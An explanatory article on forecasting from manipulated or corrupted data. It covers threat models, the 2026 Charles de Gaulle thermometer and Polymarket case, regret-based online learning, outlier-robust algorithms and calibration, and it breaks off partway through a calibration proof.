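# Adversarial and Robust Forecasting: Predicting from Manipulated or Corrupted Data

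## What forecasts depend on and how their data can be corrupted

Forecasting means estimating future values of a quantity from records of its past. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, hospitals forecast admissions, and weather services forecast temperature, and people have to act on these forecasts before the actual values are known. Adversarial and robust forecasting is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with records that may be wrong because an instrument failed or someone deliberately changed the numbers. Its methods come from three fields that developed largely separately: the theory of prediction as a game against an opponent, robust statistics (which limits the effect of a few bad values on an estimate), and the study of attacks on machine-learning models.

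### A forecaster and one false reading

A forecaster is a rule or model that maps past observations to a prediction of future values. The past observations it uses are its history window, and the number of steps ahead it predicts is its horizon. For example, a model that predicts the next 24 hourly temperatures from the last 96 has a window of 96 and a horizon of 24. A point forecast gives a single value for each future step, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution or some of its quantiles, such as the two endpoints of a range that should contain tomorrow's temperature 90% of the time.

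Most forecasting models have parameters, which are numbers that must be set before the model can predict anything. Training sets them by minimising a loss, a measure of how far predictions fall from what happened. The developer runs the model over many past windows of data, compares each prediction with the values that followed, and keeps the parameters with the lowest average loss. A common loss is squared error, where an error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 1, so a few false values in the records can strongly affect which parameters are chosen.

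The first-order autoregressive model is the simplest forecaster that shows how a false value travels. It takes the next value to be a coefficient times the last value, plus noise:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + e(t+1)

Here x(t) is the observation at time t, measured from the long-run average, a is the coefficient, and e(t+1) is a random disturbance with an average of zero. When a is between 0 and 1, the series drifts back towards its average after each disturbance. To forecast several steps ahead, one applies the rule repeatedly, setting each future disturbance to zero, so the forecast h steps ahead is a^h times the last reading.

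When the coefficient is 0.8 and the series is at its average of 0, the correct forecasts for the next three steps are all 0. If the last reading is wrong by +5, the forecasts become 4, 3.2 and 2.56, and the error keeps shrinking by a fifth with each further step. With a coefficient of 0.2, the error would nearly vanish by the third step (1, 0.2, 0.04), and with a coefficient of 1 it would never fade. A series that holds its level for longer is easier to predict, but its forecasts also carry a false reading further ahead. This model uses only the latest observation, so the next correct reading removes the error completely. A model with a history window of 96 observations keeps using the false value for 96 steps.

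A probabilistic forecast gives little protection here. Suppose the disturbances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The 90% interval for the next value should then run from about −1.6 to 1.6. The false reading shifts it to about 2.4 to 5.6 without changing its width, because the width depends on the noise and not on the last reading. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval, drops in this situation from 90% to just under 1%, and the forecast gives no sign of the error.

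### Where false values enter

In that example, the false value was in the history the model used to make its prediction. The model itself was sound and would have produced a correct forecast from correct input.

False values can also appear in the training data, where they alter the model's parameters. The model then gives bad forecasts even from correct readings. If bad records lead a developer to fit a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.8, a correct reading of 10 above average produces a forecast of 5 instead of 8. The error recurs until somebody refits the model. Deliberate corruption of training data is called poisoning.

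The third place is the record of outcomes, which people later use to score forecasts or settle contracts. Corrupting this record changes how a forecast is judged without changing the forecast itself. It can make a bad forecaster look better than a good one, so anyone who chooses between them on past scores may choose wrongly.

The same number can appear in all three places. Today's recorded temperature is the outcome for yesterday's forecast, part of the history for tomorrow's, and, once archived, training data for next year's model. The distinction still matters because correcting an error in one place does not correct it in the others. Correcting the archive, for example, does not withdraw the forecasts issued while the value was wrong.

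### Faults, attacks and threat models

A fault is an error that nobody intended, such as a stuck sensor, a slipped decimal point or a lost transmission. An attack is an error that somebody chose. The two can leave identical numbers in a file, yet they call for different assumptions. Suppose that a forecaster averages 25 readings, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1. The errors mostly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of only 0.2. An attacker who can shift each of the 25 readings by 1 will shift them all the same way and move the average by the full 1. A defence that relies on errors cancelling therefore works against many faults and fails against this attacker. (Some faults do not cancel either. A batch of sensors with the same calibration error behaves much like an attack without an author.)

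Calling a forecaster "secure" means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for pretrained forecasting models, which are trained on many series and then forecast new ones without further training.

Attacks in their scheme are either untargeted, where the attacker wants the forecast to be wrong in any way, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular false forecast, such as one with the trend reversed, the peaks enlarged or a slow drift added. Because an untargeted attacker doesn't know the future any better than the forecaster does, Zhang and colleagues have the attack push the forecast away from what the model would have predicted on clean data. That prediction is a reasonable stand-in for the true outcome,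 though moving away from it could by luck bring a poor forecast closer to the truth.

An attacker's capability is defined by a perturbation budget, which limits how much, or in how many places, the attacker may change the data. Zhang and colleagues limit both, allowing the attacker to alter at most a fraction r of the readings in the window, and none of them by more than an amount ε. With 100 readings, r = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the attacker may move up to ten readings, each by no more than half a unit. They argue that a single limit on overall size is too coarse for time series, and a simple calculation supports this. Under the Euclidean measure of size (the square root of the sum of squared changes), moving one reading by 10 counts the same as moving a hundred readings by 1, even though on a chart the first would look like a spike and the second like a slight change of level.

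How far an attacker with a given budget can shift a forecast depends on the forecaster. With the autoregressive model above, an attacker allowed to change one reading by up to 5 can shift the next forecast by up to 4 by changing the latest reading, but changing any earlier reading has no effect on that forecast.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts. This gap is sometimes small. For example, anyone who can query the autoregressive model twice, with different last readings, can calculate its coefficient from the change in the forecast. The parameters of large models are harder to recover, and experiments are needed to determine how much secrecy protects these models.

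### What "adversarial" means

The word has several meanings in the forecasting literature, and a title seldom makes clear which one its writer has in mind.

In the theory of repeated prediction, the adversary is an opponent who picks the whole sequence of outcomes, with no true series underneath and no limit on corruption. In each round, the forecaster predicts and then the opponent reveals a value. Researchers need not believe that such an opponent exists; they assume one to obtain guarantees that hold for every possible sequence. They usually adopt a modest standard of success called regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rule in some comparison class, chosen in hindsight.

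In the security literature, an adversary alters an existing, true history within a budget, and the question is how far the forecast moves. Zhang and colleagues use the term in this sense. Guarantees do not carry over between this setting and online learning. A forecaster with low regret has done nearly as well as the best comparison rule on the sequence it was given, so if someone falsified that sequence, the regret measures performance on the falsified values.

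In a generative adversarial network, a developer trains two neural networks against each other. One produces artificial data, such as an invented continuation of a time series, and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data. Each improves in response to the other. The method involves no attacker, and the real data need not be corrupted. A forecasting model built this way may produce realistic-looking forecasts, but nothing in the method makes it resistant to bad readings. The phrase "adversarial training" is especially confusing because some writers use it for this contest between networks and others for fitting a model on inputs altered to do as much harm as possible within a set limit.

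### False data and real change

Robustness to false data also conflicts with adaptation to real change. In the earlier series, the coefficient is 0.8 and the last reading is +5. If that reading is false, the right forecasts are 0, 0 and 0, and a forecaster that accepts the reading will be too high by 4, 3.2 and 2.56. If a real shock pushed the series up by 5, the right forecasts are 4, 3.2 and 2.56, and a forecaster that rejects the reading will be too low by the same amounts. Statisticians call the false reading an additive outlier and the real shock an innovation outlier, and the two look the same in this series when the forecast is due.

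A forecaster that discounts every surprising value is well protected against tampering but slow to notice a heatwave. How far to discount depends on how often surprises turn out to be false and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and neither figure is in the series. A later reading, a second instrument, or an inspection of the sensor can usually settle whether a surprising value is real. All three played a part in a case from Paris in 2026.

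### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Météo-France, the French national weather service, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. In April 2026 Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. The recorded temperature jumped on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, and both spikes set the official high for their day. On 15 April, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the reading had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while humidity dropped abruptly. Figures in The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* show that the reading was back to about 16 °C half an hour after the peak.

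Bets on those two days totalled roughly $1.4 million, and The Straits Times put each day's total at more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month. Accounts of the winnings differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports wins of $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April, both for bets on a high of 22 °C. The Straits Times, working from Polymarket's data, describes a win of more than $21,000 on 15 April for a bet against a high of 18 °C. The discrepancy has some bearing on the threat model. If someone did interfere with the sensor, a bet against 18 °C required only a different maximum, which is an untargeted goal, while a bet on 22 °C required one particular value and so closer control over the instrument.

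In either case, the possibly false value was in the outcome record, and corrupting that record requires no access to a forecasting model or knowledge of one. Suppose one forecaster had predicted a high of 19 °C for 15 April and another had predicted 22 °C. Their errors would be 0.2 and 3.2 degrees against the afternoon's peak of 18.8 °C, but 2.9 and 0.1 degrees against the recorded 21.9 °C, so the less accurate forecaster would score better. The recorded value could also distort later forecasts that use it as input. For example, it would have raised the 16 April forecast of a first-order autoregressive model of daily highs with a coefficient of 0.8 by about 2.5 degrees.

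Using the daily maximum made this much easier. If a station logs a temperature every six minutes, or 240 times a day, and two of those readings are 5 degrees too high, the day's average rises by 0.04 degrees, too little for anyone to notice or bet on. The maximum on 15 April rose by 3.1 degrees, which a single reading is enough to cause. The maximum is vulnerable only to readings that are too high, because a false low reading in the evening would not have changed the afternoon's maximum.

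The evidence for tampering comes from weather data and an inspection of the station. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company and had set up alerts for extreme swings, told The New York Times, in a report republished by The Spokesman-Review, that the jump appeared at only one station. NPR (2026) shows the spike beside readings from another Paris sensor and reports that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The drop in humidity fits local heating of the instrument, since relative humidity falls when air warms without gaining moisture. Météo-France had its technicians inspect the station, then complained to the airport police of tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data. The physical findings are probably the most important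 evidence, because even when statistics show that a reading is wrong, they can hardly show on their own that someone intended it. The agency has not said publicly what the findings were.

The rest is suspicion, and the hairdryer and cigarette lighter in much of the coverage are guesses from online forums. No published evidence ties any bettor to the sensor, although NPR reports that one winning trader later deleted their account. Kennedy and colleagues open their report by stating the tampering as fact, but later say that nobody has confirmed the exact cause.

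Prosecutors in Bobigny, near the airport, first handled the case. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to the national anti-cybercrime office, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator. On 16 July ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, on the ground that the site advertised illegal gambling. The order does not establish that anyone tampered with the thermometer. The French wording, quoted in La Gazette France's *La France bloque l'accès au site de paris sur l'actualité Polymarket* (2026), is only that the sensors "auraient pu être piratées" (may have been hacked). By early October 2026 there was no public report of an arrest, a charge or a conclusion.

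By then Polymarket had long since switched to a thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget, whose readings it used to settle its Paris bets from 19 April. This removed the suspect instrument from the contracts, but one bad reading can still distort a daily maximum from any single station. The switch also meant that a model fitted to Charles de Gaulle now had to predict a different series. The two airports may not have the same typical highs, so the model should learn from any lasting gap between its forecasts and the new readings, which would reflect a real change rather than corrupted data.

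## Forecasting as a repeated game against an opponent who chooses the data

In the prediction game, a forecaster and an opponent meet over T rounds, one for each value of the series. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give the standard version. The forecaster can consult N experts, which are simply rules that each produce a forecast. An expert may be a statistical model, a human judge or a constant such as "always 0.5". Each round has four steps:

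1. The opponent fixes the next outcome in secret and sets the experts' forecasts, which the forecaster sees.
2. The forecaster issues a forecast.
3. The opponent reveals the outcome.
4. The forecaster and every expert incur a loss that depends on how far their forecasts fell from the outcome.

The forecaster remembers all past losses and can give more weight to experts with good records. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and choose outcomes that make those records misleading.

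### Why regret replaces total loss

No forecaster can guarantee a small total loss in this game. Suppose that outcomes are 0 or 1, the forecaster must answer 0 or 1, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss. An opponent who knows the forecaster's rule can work out each answer in advance and choose the other value, so the forecaster is wrong in every round (Li, Yang and Zhou, 2018, *Online Learning*, University of Washington lecture notes). Answering at random prevents this, but an opponent who tosses a fair coin for each outcome still makes every forecaster wrong half the time on average.

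The same limit applies to forecasts between 0 and 1. If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, the opponent can choose whichever of 0 and 1 is farther from the forecast, so the loss in each round is at least 0.5. Always forecasting 0.5 requires no learning and gives a total loss of exactly T/2 over T rounds, which is the lowest total anyone can guarantee.

Researchers therefore use regret, with the experts as the comparison class: the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best expert.

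In the game with 0 or 1 answers, the two experts could be "always 0" and "always 1". Exactly one of them loses each round, so the better one loses at most T/2 of the T rounds. A forecaster who loses all T rounds has a regret of at least T/2. This regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per round does not shrink. The aim is sublinear regret, where the average falls towards zero as T grows.

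Minimax regret measures the difficulty of a game. Each forecasting strategy has a largest regret that an opponent can inflict on it, and the minimax regret is the smallest of these. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) describe it as the expected regret of an optimal player facing an optimal adversary, and call a game learnable if its minimax regret is sublinear in the number of rounds. The game with 0 or 1 answers is not learnable for deterministic forecasters, but it is learnable if they may randomise.

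### The exponential weights algorithm

A simple algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It gives each expert the weight exp(−η · L), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. The forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

Suppose η is 0.5, expert A's total loss is 3, and expert B's is 5. Their weights are 0.223 and 0.082, so A has 73% of the total weight and B has 27%. If A forecasts 0.9 and B forecasts 0.3, the algorithm forecasts about 0.74. If the outcome is 0 and the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, A loses 0.9 and B loses 0.3, and A's share drops to 67%. Experts who do badly lose influence quickly, but their weight never reaches zero, so they can recover.

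Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret of this algorithm is at most √((T/2) ln N) for every sequence of outcomes. They assume that losses are between 0 and 1 and that the loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. In the proof, they track the sum of all the weights, W, which starts at N because each of the N experts starts with a weight of 1.

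The best expert sets a lower limit on W. The final sum is at least as large as that expert's own weight, so

ln(W/N) ≥ −η · (best expert's loss) − ln N

The forecaster's losses set an upper limit. In each round W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η · loss) over the experts. By a classical inequality due to Hoeffding, the logarithm of this factor is at most −η times the experts' weighted average loss, plus η²/8. Convexity makes the forecaster's own loss no larger than that weighted average, so it can take the average's place. Adding up all T rounds gives

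ln(W/N) ≤ −η · (forecaster's loss) + η²T/8

Combining the two limits and dividing by η leaves

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A low learning rate makes the first term large because the algorithm is slow to reduce the weight of poor experts, while a high rate makes the second term large because the algorithm changes the weights too much after single rounds. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the terms equal and gives the bound.

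With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and each term is about 17, so regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises only to 59, because it depends on the logarithm of N. With 10 experts and 100,000 rounds, it is 339, or 0.0034 a round. No forecaster can guarantee a smaller bound for all values of T and N.

This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. Li and colleagues give a version in which η shrinks over the rounds, with a bound of √(T ln N), or about 48 in the example. One can also restart the algorithm with a new η for periods of increasing length, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this multiplies the original bound by 3.41, to about 116.

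Regret can be much lower when the loss is exp-concave, meaning that exp(−σ · loss) is a concave function of the forecast for some positive σ. Squared error is exp-concave with σ = 1/2 when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues prove that exponential weights has regret of at most (ln N)/σ for such losses, where N is the number of experts. For squared error with 10 experts, this bound is about 4.6 in total, however long the game lasts.

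### Competing with the best ARMA model

People who forecast time series usually want to match the best model in a whole family, with coefficients that can take any value in a range. Anava, Hazan and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning for Time Series Prediction*, did this for autoregressive moving average (ARMA) models, which forecast from past disturbances as well as past values. The simplest adds one term to the first-order autoregressive model:

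x(t) = a · x(t−1) + b · e(t−1) + e(t)

The general model uses k past values and q past disturbances.

The forecaster sees the series x but never the disturbances e, so even someone who knew a and b exactly could not compute the forecast a · x(t−1) + b · e(t−1). For the same reason, nobody can calculate afterward which ARMA coefficients would have done best. Anava and colleagues therefore call direct competition with the best ARMA model ill-defined.

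Their solution is to use a longer autoregression instead. The model equation gives each hidden disturbance in terms of observed values and an older disturbance, so one can substitute repeatedly. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, the ARMA forecast becomes

0.3 · x(t−1) + 0.15 · x(t−2) + 0.075 · x(t−3) + …

with each coefficient half the one before. After ten substitutions, the hidden disturbance that remains has a coefficient of about 0.0005 in size and hardly matters. An autoregression on the last ten or so values can therefore forecast almost as well as the ARMA model while using only observed data. The number of extra values it needs grows with the logarithm of T. In this example it is about 10 for 1,000 rounds and 20 for a million, if the other constants in the formula equal 1.

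The forecaster still has to learn the coefficients of this autoregression as the data arrive. Anava and colleagues give two algorithms for doing so:

- ARMA-OGD uses online gradient descent. After each round it moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. For convex losses its regret against the best ARMA model is of order √T.
- ARMA-ONS uses the online Newton step, which also keeps a matrix of past gradients and uses it to scale each step. For exp-concave losses its regret is of order log T, multiplied by factors that depend on the length of the autoregression. For squared error the full bound is of order k log T + q log² T.

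These results hold even if an opponent chooses a different distribution for the disturbances at every step. However, the disturbances must be independent with mean zero, the series must stay within fixed limits, and the absolute values of the coefficients on past disturbances must sum to less than 1. If the opponent can choose the disturbances themselves, the guarantee is weaker because it compares the algorithms only with the coefficients that generated the series, and some other ARMA model might have done better in hindsight.

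In experiments on artificial series, Anava and colleagues compared both algorithms with a method that estimates the hidden disturbances and with the standard Yule–Walker fit, averaging over 20 runs. ARMA-ONS came close to the lowest possible error when the disturbances were independent and normal, and it did best when the coefficients drifted slowly. In another test, each disturbance was centred on the previous one, and the average squared error of ARMA-ONS still approached 0.09, the variance of the unpredictable part. This result is encouraging, but the proof does not explain it, because the absolute values of the coefficients on past disturbances in that test sum to about 1.6, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

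The opponent in this work controls the disturbances, which are innovation outliers in the sense introduced earlier. The guarantee covers these disturbances to the series itself, but not errors in recording it.

### Solving the game exactly

Koolen, Malek and colleagues (2015), in *Minimax Time Series Prediction*, drop the ARMA model and ask for the best possible strategy against an opponent who may choose any values up to a size of 1. The forecaster competes with a smooth sequence c, drawn through the data with full hindsight. If f(t) is the forecast, then

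regret = Σ (f(t) − x(t))² − min over c of [ Σ (c(t) − x(t))² + λ Σ (c(t) − c(t−1))² ]

The last term penalises the comparison sequence for changing between steps, and a larger λ makes it change more slowly.

The forecaster can solve the game backwards, finding the best forecast for the final round against the worst final value, then doing the same for each earlier round. This is usually impractical for long games, because the best forecast may depend on the past in complicated ways. With squared error, however, it remains a weighted sum of past values, with weights that fall off exponentially with age, and a computer can update it in constant time per round. The optimal forecast is thus close in form to exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method.

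Koolen and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of order T/√(1+λ) on the minimax regret. Over 1,000 rounds, this is on the order of 100 when λ is about 100, and 10 when λ is about 10,000. If λ stays fixed as T grows, regret grows linearly. A comparison sequence that can bend freely can fit any data closely in hindsight, and no forecaster can match it.

The strategy still works when values exceed the assumed limit, but the regret bound then grows with the square of each value, so a value of 10 can add 100 times as much to the bound as a value of 1 in the same round.

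### An opponent who can corrupt one expert at a time

Real opponents seldom control every outcome. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020), in *Prediction against a limited adversary*, study an opponent who picks one expert in each round and decides whether that expert will be right or wrong. The other experts are each right with a fixed probability known to both sides. The forecaster picks an expert to follow without seeing the opponent's choice. Another approach, common in control theory, limits the total energy of the disturbances.

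The opponent wants to make all the experts equally good on average, so that the forecaster gains nothing by choosing carefully. With one interference per round, this is possible for some sets of experts but not others. If one expert is right 90% of the time and another 10%, the opponent can bring both to 50% by making the good one wrong in 44% of rounds and the bad one right in another 44%. This is feasible because it uses only 89% of the rounds (figures are rounded). With two experts at 90% and two at 10%, the same plan would need about 1.8 interferences per round, and the condition that Bayraktar and colleagues derive rules out any other plan for equalising them.

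They also find that the long-run growth of regret depends heavily on how regret is defined. The usual definition compares the forecaster only with the best expert, while a slight variation also gives some credit for beating the average expert. In the game with four experts, a forecaster who follows the stronger ones can steadily outperform the average, which lowers regret only under the second definition.

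### When the best comparator is poor

Low regret is of little use if every expert is bad. If the best of 10 experts loses an average of 0.4 a round, the bound for 1,000 rounds allows the forecaster to lose an average of 0.434. Anava and colleagues met this problem in their experiments. Their algorithms did better than the two older methods on monthly sea-surface temperatures, but all the methods did badly on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. Anava and colleagues concluded that ARMA is probably the wrong model for such data, in which case a forecaster could nearly match the best ARMA model and still predict badly.

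Adding better experts is the obvious remedy, and with exponential weights it adds little regret because the regret bound depends on N only through its logarithm. The game with smooth comparison sequences shows the limit of this remedy. A class rich enough to fit any data in hindsight always contains an excellent comparator, but no forecaster can guarantee low regret against it. Low regret also does not ensure calibration, the property that events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of those cases.

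### Opponents who react to forecasts

Regret compares the forecaster with an expert on the same sequence of outcomes. This makes sense if the opponent is oblivious, meaning outcomes do not depend on earlier forecasts. Many real outcomes do depend on them. Drivers avoid a road when heavy traffic is forecast, and traders move prices by reacting to price forecasts. A different forecaster would then have faced different outcomes, which ordinary regret does not account for.

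*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that ordinary regret can be badly misleading. Suppose a player chooses between two options in each of T rounds and picks the first option with probability p in round one. The opponent assigns no loss in that round. If the player picked the first option, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Otherwise, it assigns no loss in any round. The player's expected loss is about pT. Ordinary regret is zero because both options would have had the same loss in each round. Yet a player who had chosen the second option from the start would have lost nothing.

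A player can lower ordinary regret by doing badly on purpose. If choosing a certain option always makes the opponent assign a loss of 1 to every option in the next round, a player who keeps choosing it makes every alternative look equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise argues that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the player's loss with what the best fixed option would have lost if the player had used it throughout and the opponent had reacted to it. They prove by example that an opponent whose reactions are unrestricted can make any player's policy regret grow linearly with the number of rounds, so this game is not learnable.

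It becomes learnable if the opponent's memory is limited to the player's last m choices. The player can then hold each choice for a block of τ rounds and treat the block's average loss as the result of a single round. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of each block, so most of the block shows how the opponent responds to the current choice. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(T) after T rounds, the version with blocks has a policy regret of at most

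τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For example, if an algorithm has R(T) = √T and the opponent remembers one earlier choice, using blocks of 100 rounds over a million rounds gives a bound of about 20,000, or 0.02 per round, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000. In general, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

Richer feedback can remove this penalty. Dekel and colleagues report that a player can achieve √T against an opponent with limited memory if the player learns after each round the loss that every possible history of choices would have produced. Forecasters rarely have this information. A traffic forecaster, for example, cannot observe how traffic would have flowed after a forecast they did not publish.

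### Regret when some rounds are false

A forecaster can also have low regret on a falsified record and still be inaccurate. Suppose expert A loses 0.1 and expert B loses 0.2 in each of 900 clean rounds. In another 100 rounds, someone falsifies the outcome so that A appears to lose 1 and B appears to lose nothing. In the falsified record, A has lost 190 and B has lost 180. A forecaster that copied B in every round therefore has zero regret, even though it lost 180 in the clean rounds and A lost only 90.

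In that example, the loss in each round is at most 1, which limits the damage from each false outcome. Many practical algorithms have no such limit. They adapt their step sizes to the largest gradients seen so far (the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters). One enormous false value can shrink every later step and slow learning for the rest of the game.

van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, change what the forecaster has to achieve. They define robust regret, which counts losses only on clean rounds, for both the forecaster and the comparator. The forecaster does not know which rounds are clean, only that at most k are not. False values may be of any size and may appear at any time.

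One method places a filter in front of an ordinary learning algorithm. The filter keeps a list of the k+1 largest gradients seen so far, including the current one. If the current gradient is more than twice the smallest on the list, the algorithm skips the round and leaves its parameters unchanged. Suppose k is 2, clean rounds have produced gradients of up to 6, and two false readings then produce gradients of 100 and 160. When the first arrives, the smallest gradient on the list is at most 6, so the limit is at most 12 and the algorithm skips the round. When the second arrives, the list is 160, 100 and 6, so the limit is 12 and the algorithm skips that round too.

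In the proof, at least one entry on the list comes from a clean round, because the list has k+1 entries and at most k rounds are false. The smallest entry therefore cannot exceed G, the largest clean gradient, and no gradient above 2G reaches the algorithm. The filter sometimes skips clean rounds, but each skipped gradient joins the list, and the smallest entry at least doubles after every k+1 skipped rounds. It cannot keep doubling without passing G, so skipped clean rounds add less than a fixed multiple of G(k+1) to the regret, however long the game lasts.

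With online gradient descent as the learning algorithm, robust regret is at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where D is the greatest distance between two permitted settings of the parameters. For 10,000 rounds, the expression in brackets is 102 with no false rounds, about 209 with 50 and about 2,134 with 1,000. A number of false rounds up to about √T, which is 100 here, leaves the growth rate unchanged. A fixed share of false rounds, such as 10%, makes the bound linear.

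van Erven and colleagues also prove that a cost proportional to k is unavoidable. Suppose the first k rounds push the best parameter value up or down at random, with equal force. Perhaps every upward push is false, or perhaps every downward push is. The data fit both stories equally well, but the two imply different best values, so any forecaster must do badly under one of them. The expected cost is at least DGk/4, even though none of the false rounds looks unusual.

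A forecaster can tolerate more than √T false rounds if they are all extreme. Suppose the gradients are independent draws from one distribution, and only rounds with gradients in the top 10%, for example, count as outliers. A modified filter that estimates the cut-off from past data then keeps robust regret sublinear, even though a tenth of the rounds are outliers. This suits heavy-tailed noise and some sensor glitches, but an attacker can get around the filter by keeping false values moderate.

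The basic filter requires k as an input. If k is too low, false values can fill the whole list and the guarantee fails, while a high k makes the bound larger and causes the filter to skip more clean rounds. *LEARN* (2024) extends this work to the case where k is unknown by replacing the filter with an invex loss, which may be non-convex but has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. It also uses dynamic regret, which lets the comparator change from round to round and so suits drifting series better.

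In a time series, k can be much larger than the number of false readings. An autoregression on the last 10 values uses each reading once as an outcome and then as an input to the next 10 forecasts, so one false reading can spoil 11 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of about 100 false rounds therefore covers only about nine isolated false readings. Robust regret also excludes those 11 rounds from the score, so it guarantees nothing about the forecasts made while the false value was in the history window.

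## Calibrated probabilities and valid intervals for any sequence of outcomes

A forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, even when an opponent picks the outcomes. For example, it will rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can similarly guarantee the coverage of prediction intervals. Both guarantees concern averages over many rounds, and some useless forecasts satisfy them.

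### Calibration error

Suppose that each outcome is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. To measure calibration, one groups the rounds by forecast. For each forecast value p, n(p) is the number of rounds with that forecast and m(p) is the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Then

calibration error = Σ over p of |m(p) − p · n(p)|

If a forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of rain on 100 days and 0.8 on 50 days, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated when it rains on 30 days in the first group and 40 in the second. If it rains on 36 and 37 days instead, the calibration error is 6 + 3 = 9, or 0.06 per round. As with regret, the aim is for the error to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T.

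Calibration must group rounds by forecast, because even a poor forecaster can match the overall average of the outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a forecaster that predicts 0 in the first round and then repeats the last outcome. The sum of its forecasts never differs from the sum of the outcomes by more than 1. But on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, it is wrong in every round after the first, and its calibration error over an even number T of rounds is T − 1.

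### Why deterministic forecasters fail

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a forecaster who consistently follows the rules of probability must expect to be well calibrated. That expectation rests on the forecaster's own beliefs, which an opponent need not share. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no set of starting beliefs produces calibrated forecasts on every sequence of outcomes.

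Dawid described an opponent that defeats any deterministic forecasting rule. The opponent works out the next forecast in advance, makes the event happen if the forecast is below 0.5, and otherwise prevents it. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5, the event never happens, and if they respond by switching to 0.2, it happens every time. Rounds with the same forecast always have the same outcome, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. Each error is at least 0.5, so the calibration error over T rounds is at least T/2.

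The philosopher Gordon Belot credits Oakes and Dawid with showing that no forecasting system is calibrated on every sequence, even when calibration is checked in only two groups of forecasts, those below 0.5 and all others.

Oakes's own proof uses an opponent who randomises, so that the event happens with a probability that depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, the opponent could add 0.5 to any forecast up to 0.5 and subtract any higher forecast from 1. The event would then follow 80% of forecasts of 0.3 and 30% of forecasts of 0.7. The probability jumps from 1 to 0.5 as the forecast rises above 0.5. Any rule that works must have a jump somewhere, because a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself always equals its input at some point, and the forecaster could safely forecast that value.

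Dawid's opponent also relies on a jump at 0.5. Forecasters can deal with this by randomising, so that the opponent does not know which side of 0.5 the forecast will fall on, or by using a form of calibration in which tiny differences between forecasts hardly matter.

### Randomising the forecast

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together. An opponent who chooses the outcomes may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must fix each outcome before the forecaster draws the forecast for it.

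Suppose the forecaster picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chance in each round. If the opponent makes the event happen in half the rounds, the event follows about half the forecasts of each value, so each value differs from the event's frequency by only about 0.01. If the event happens more often, it follows both forecasts too often, and the forecaster can raise both values. Foster (1999) showed in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* that randomising between two very close forecasts is always enough, so the forecaster only needs to hide which of the two it will pick.

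Many people found the result hard to believe. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the ground that it could not be true, and that seven years passed between the technical report and publication. Hart's own proof, which dates from 1995, is short. It limits the forecaster to N evenly spaced values, such as 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 when N is 10, and has five steps:

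1. Suppose that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including how the opponent randomises. The forecaster then knows the probability of the event in each round and can forecast it, rounded to the nearest permitted value.
2. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error per round.
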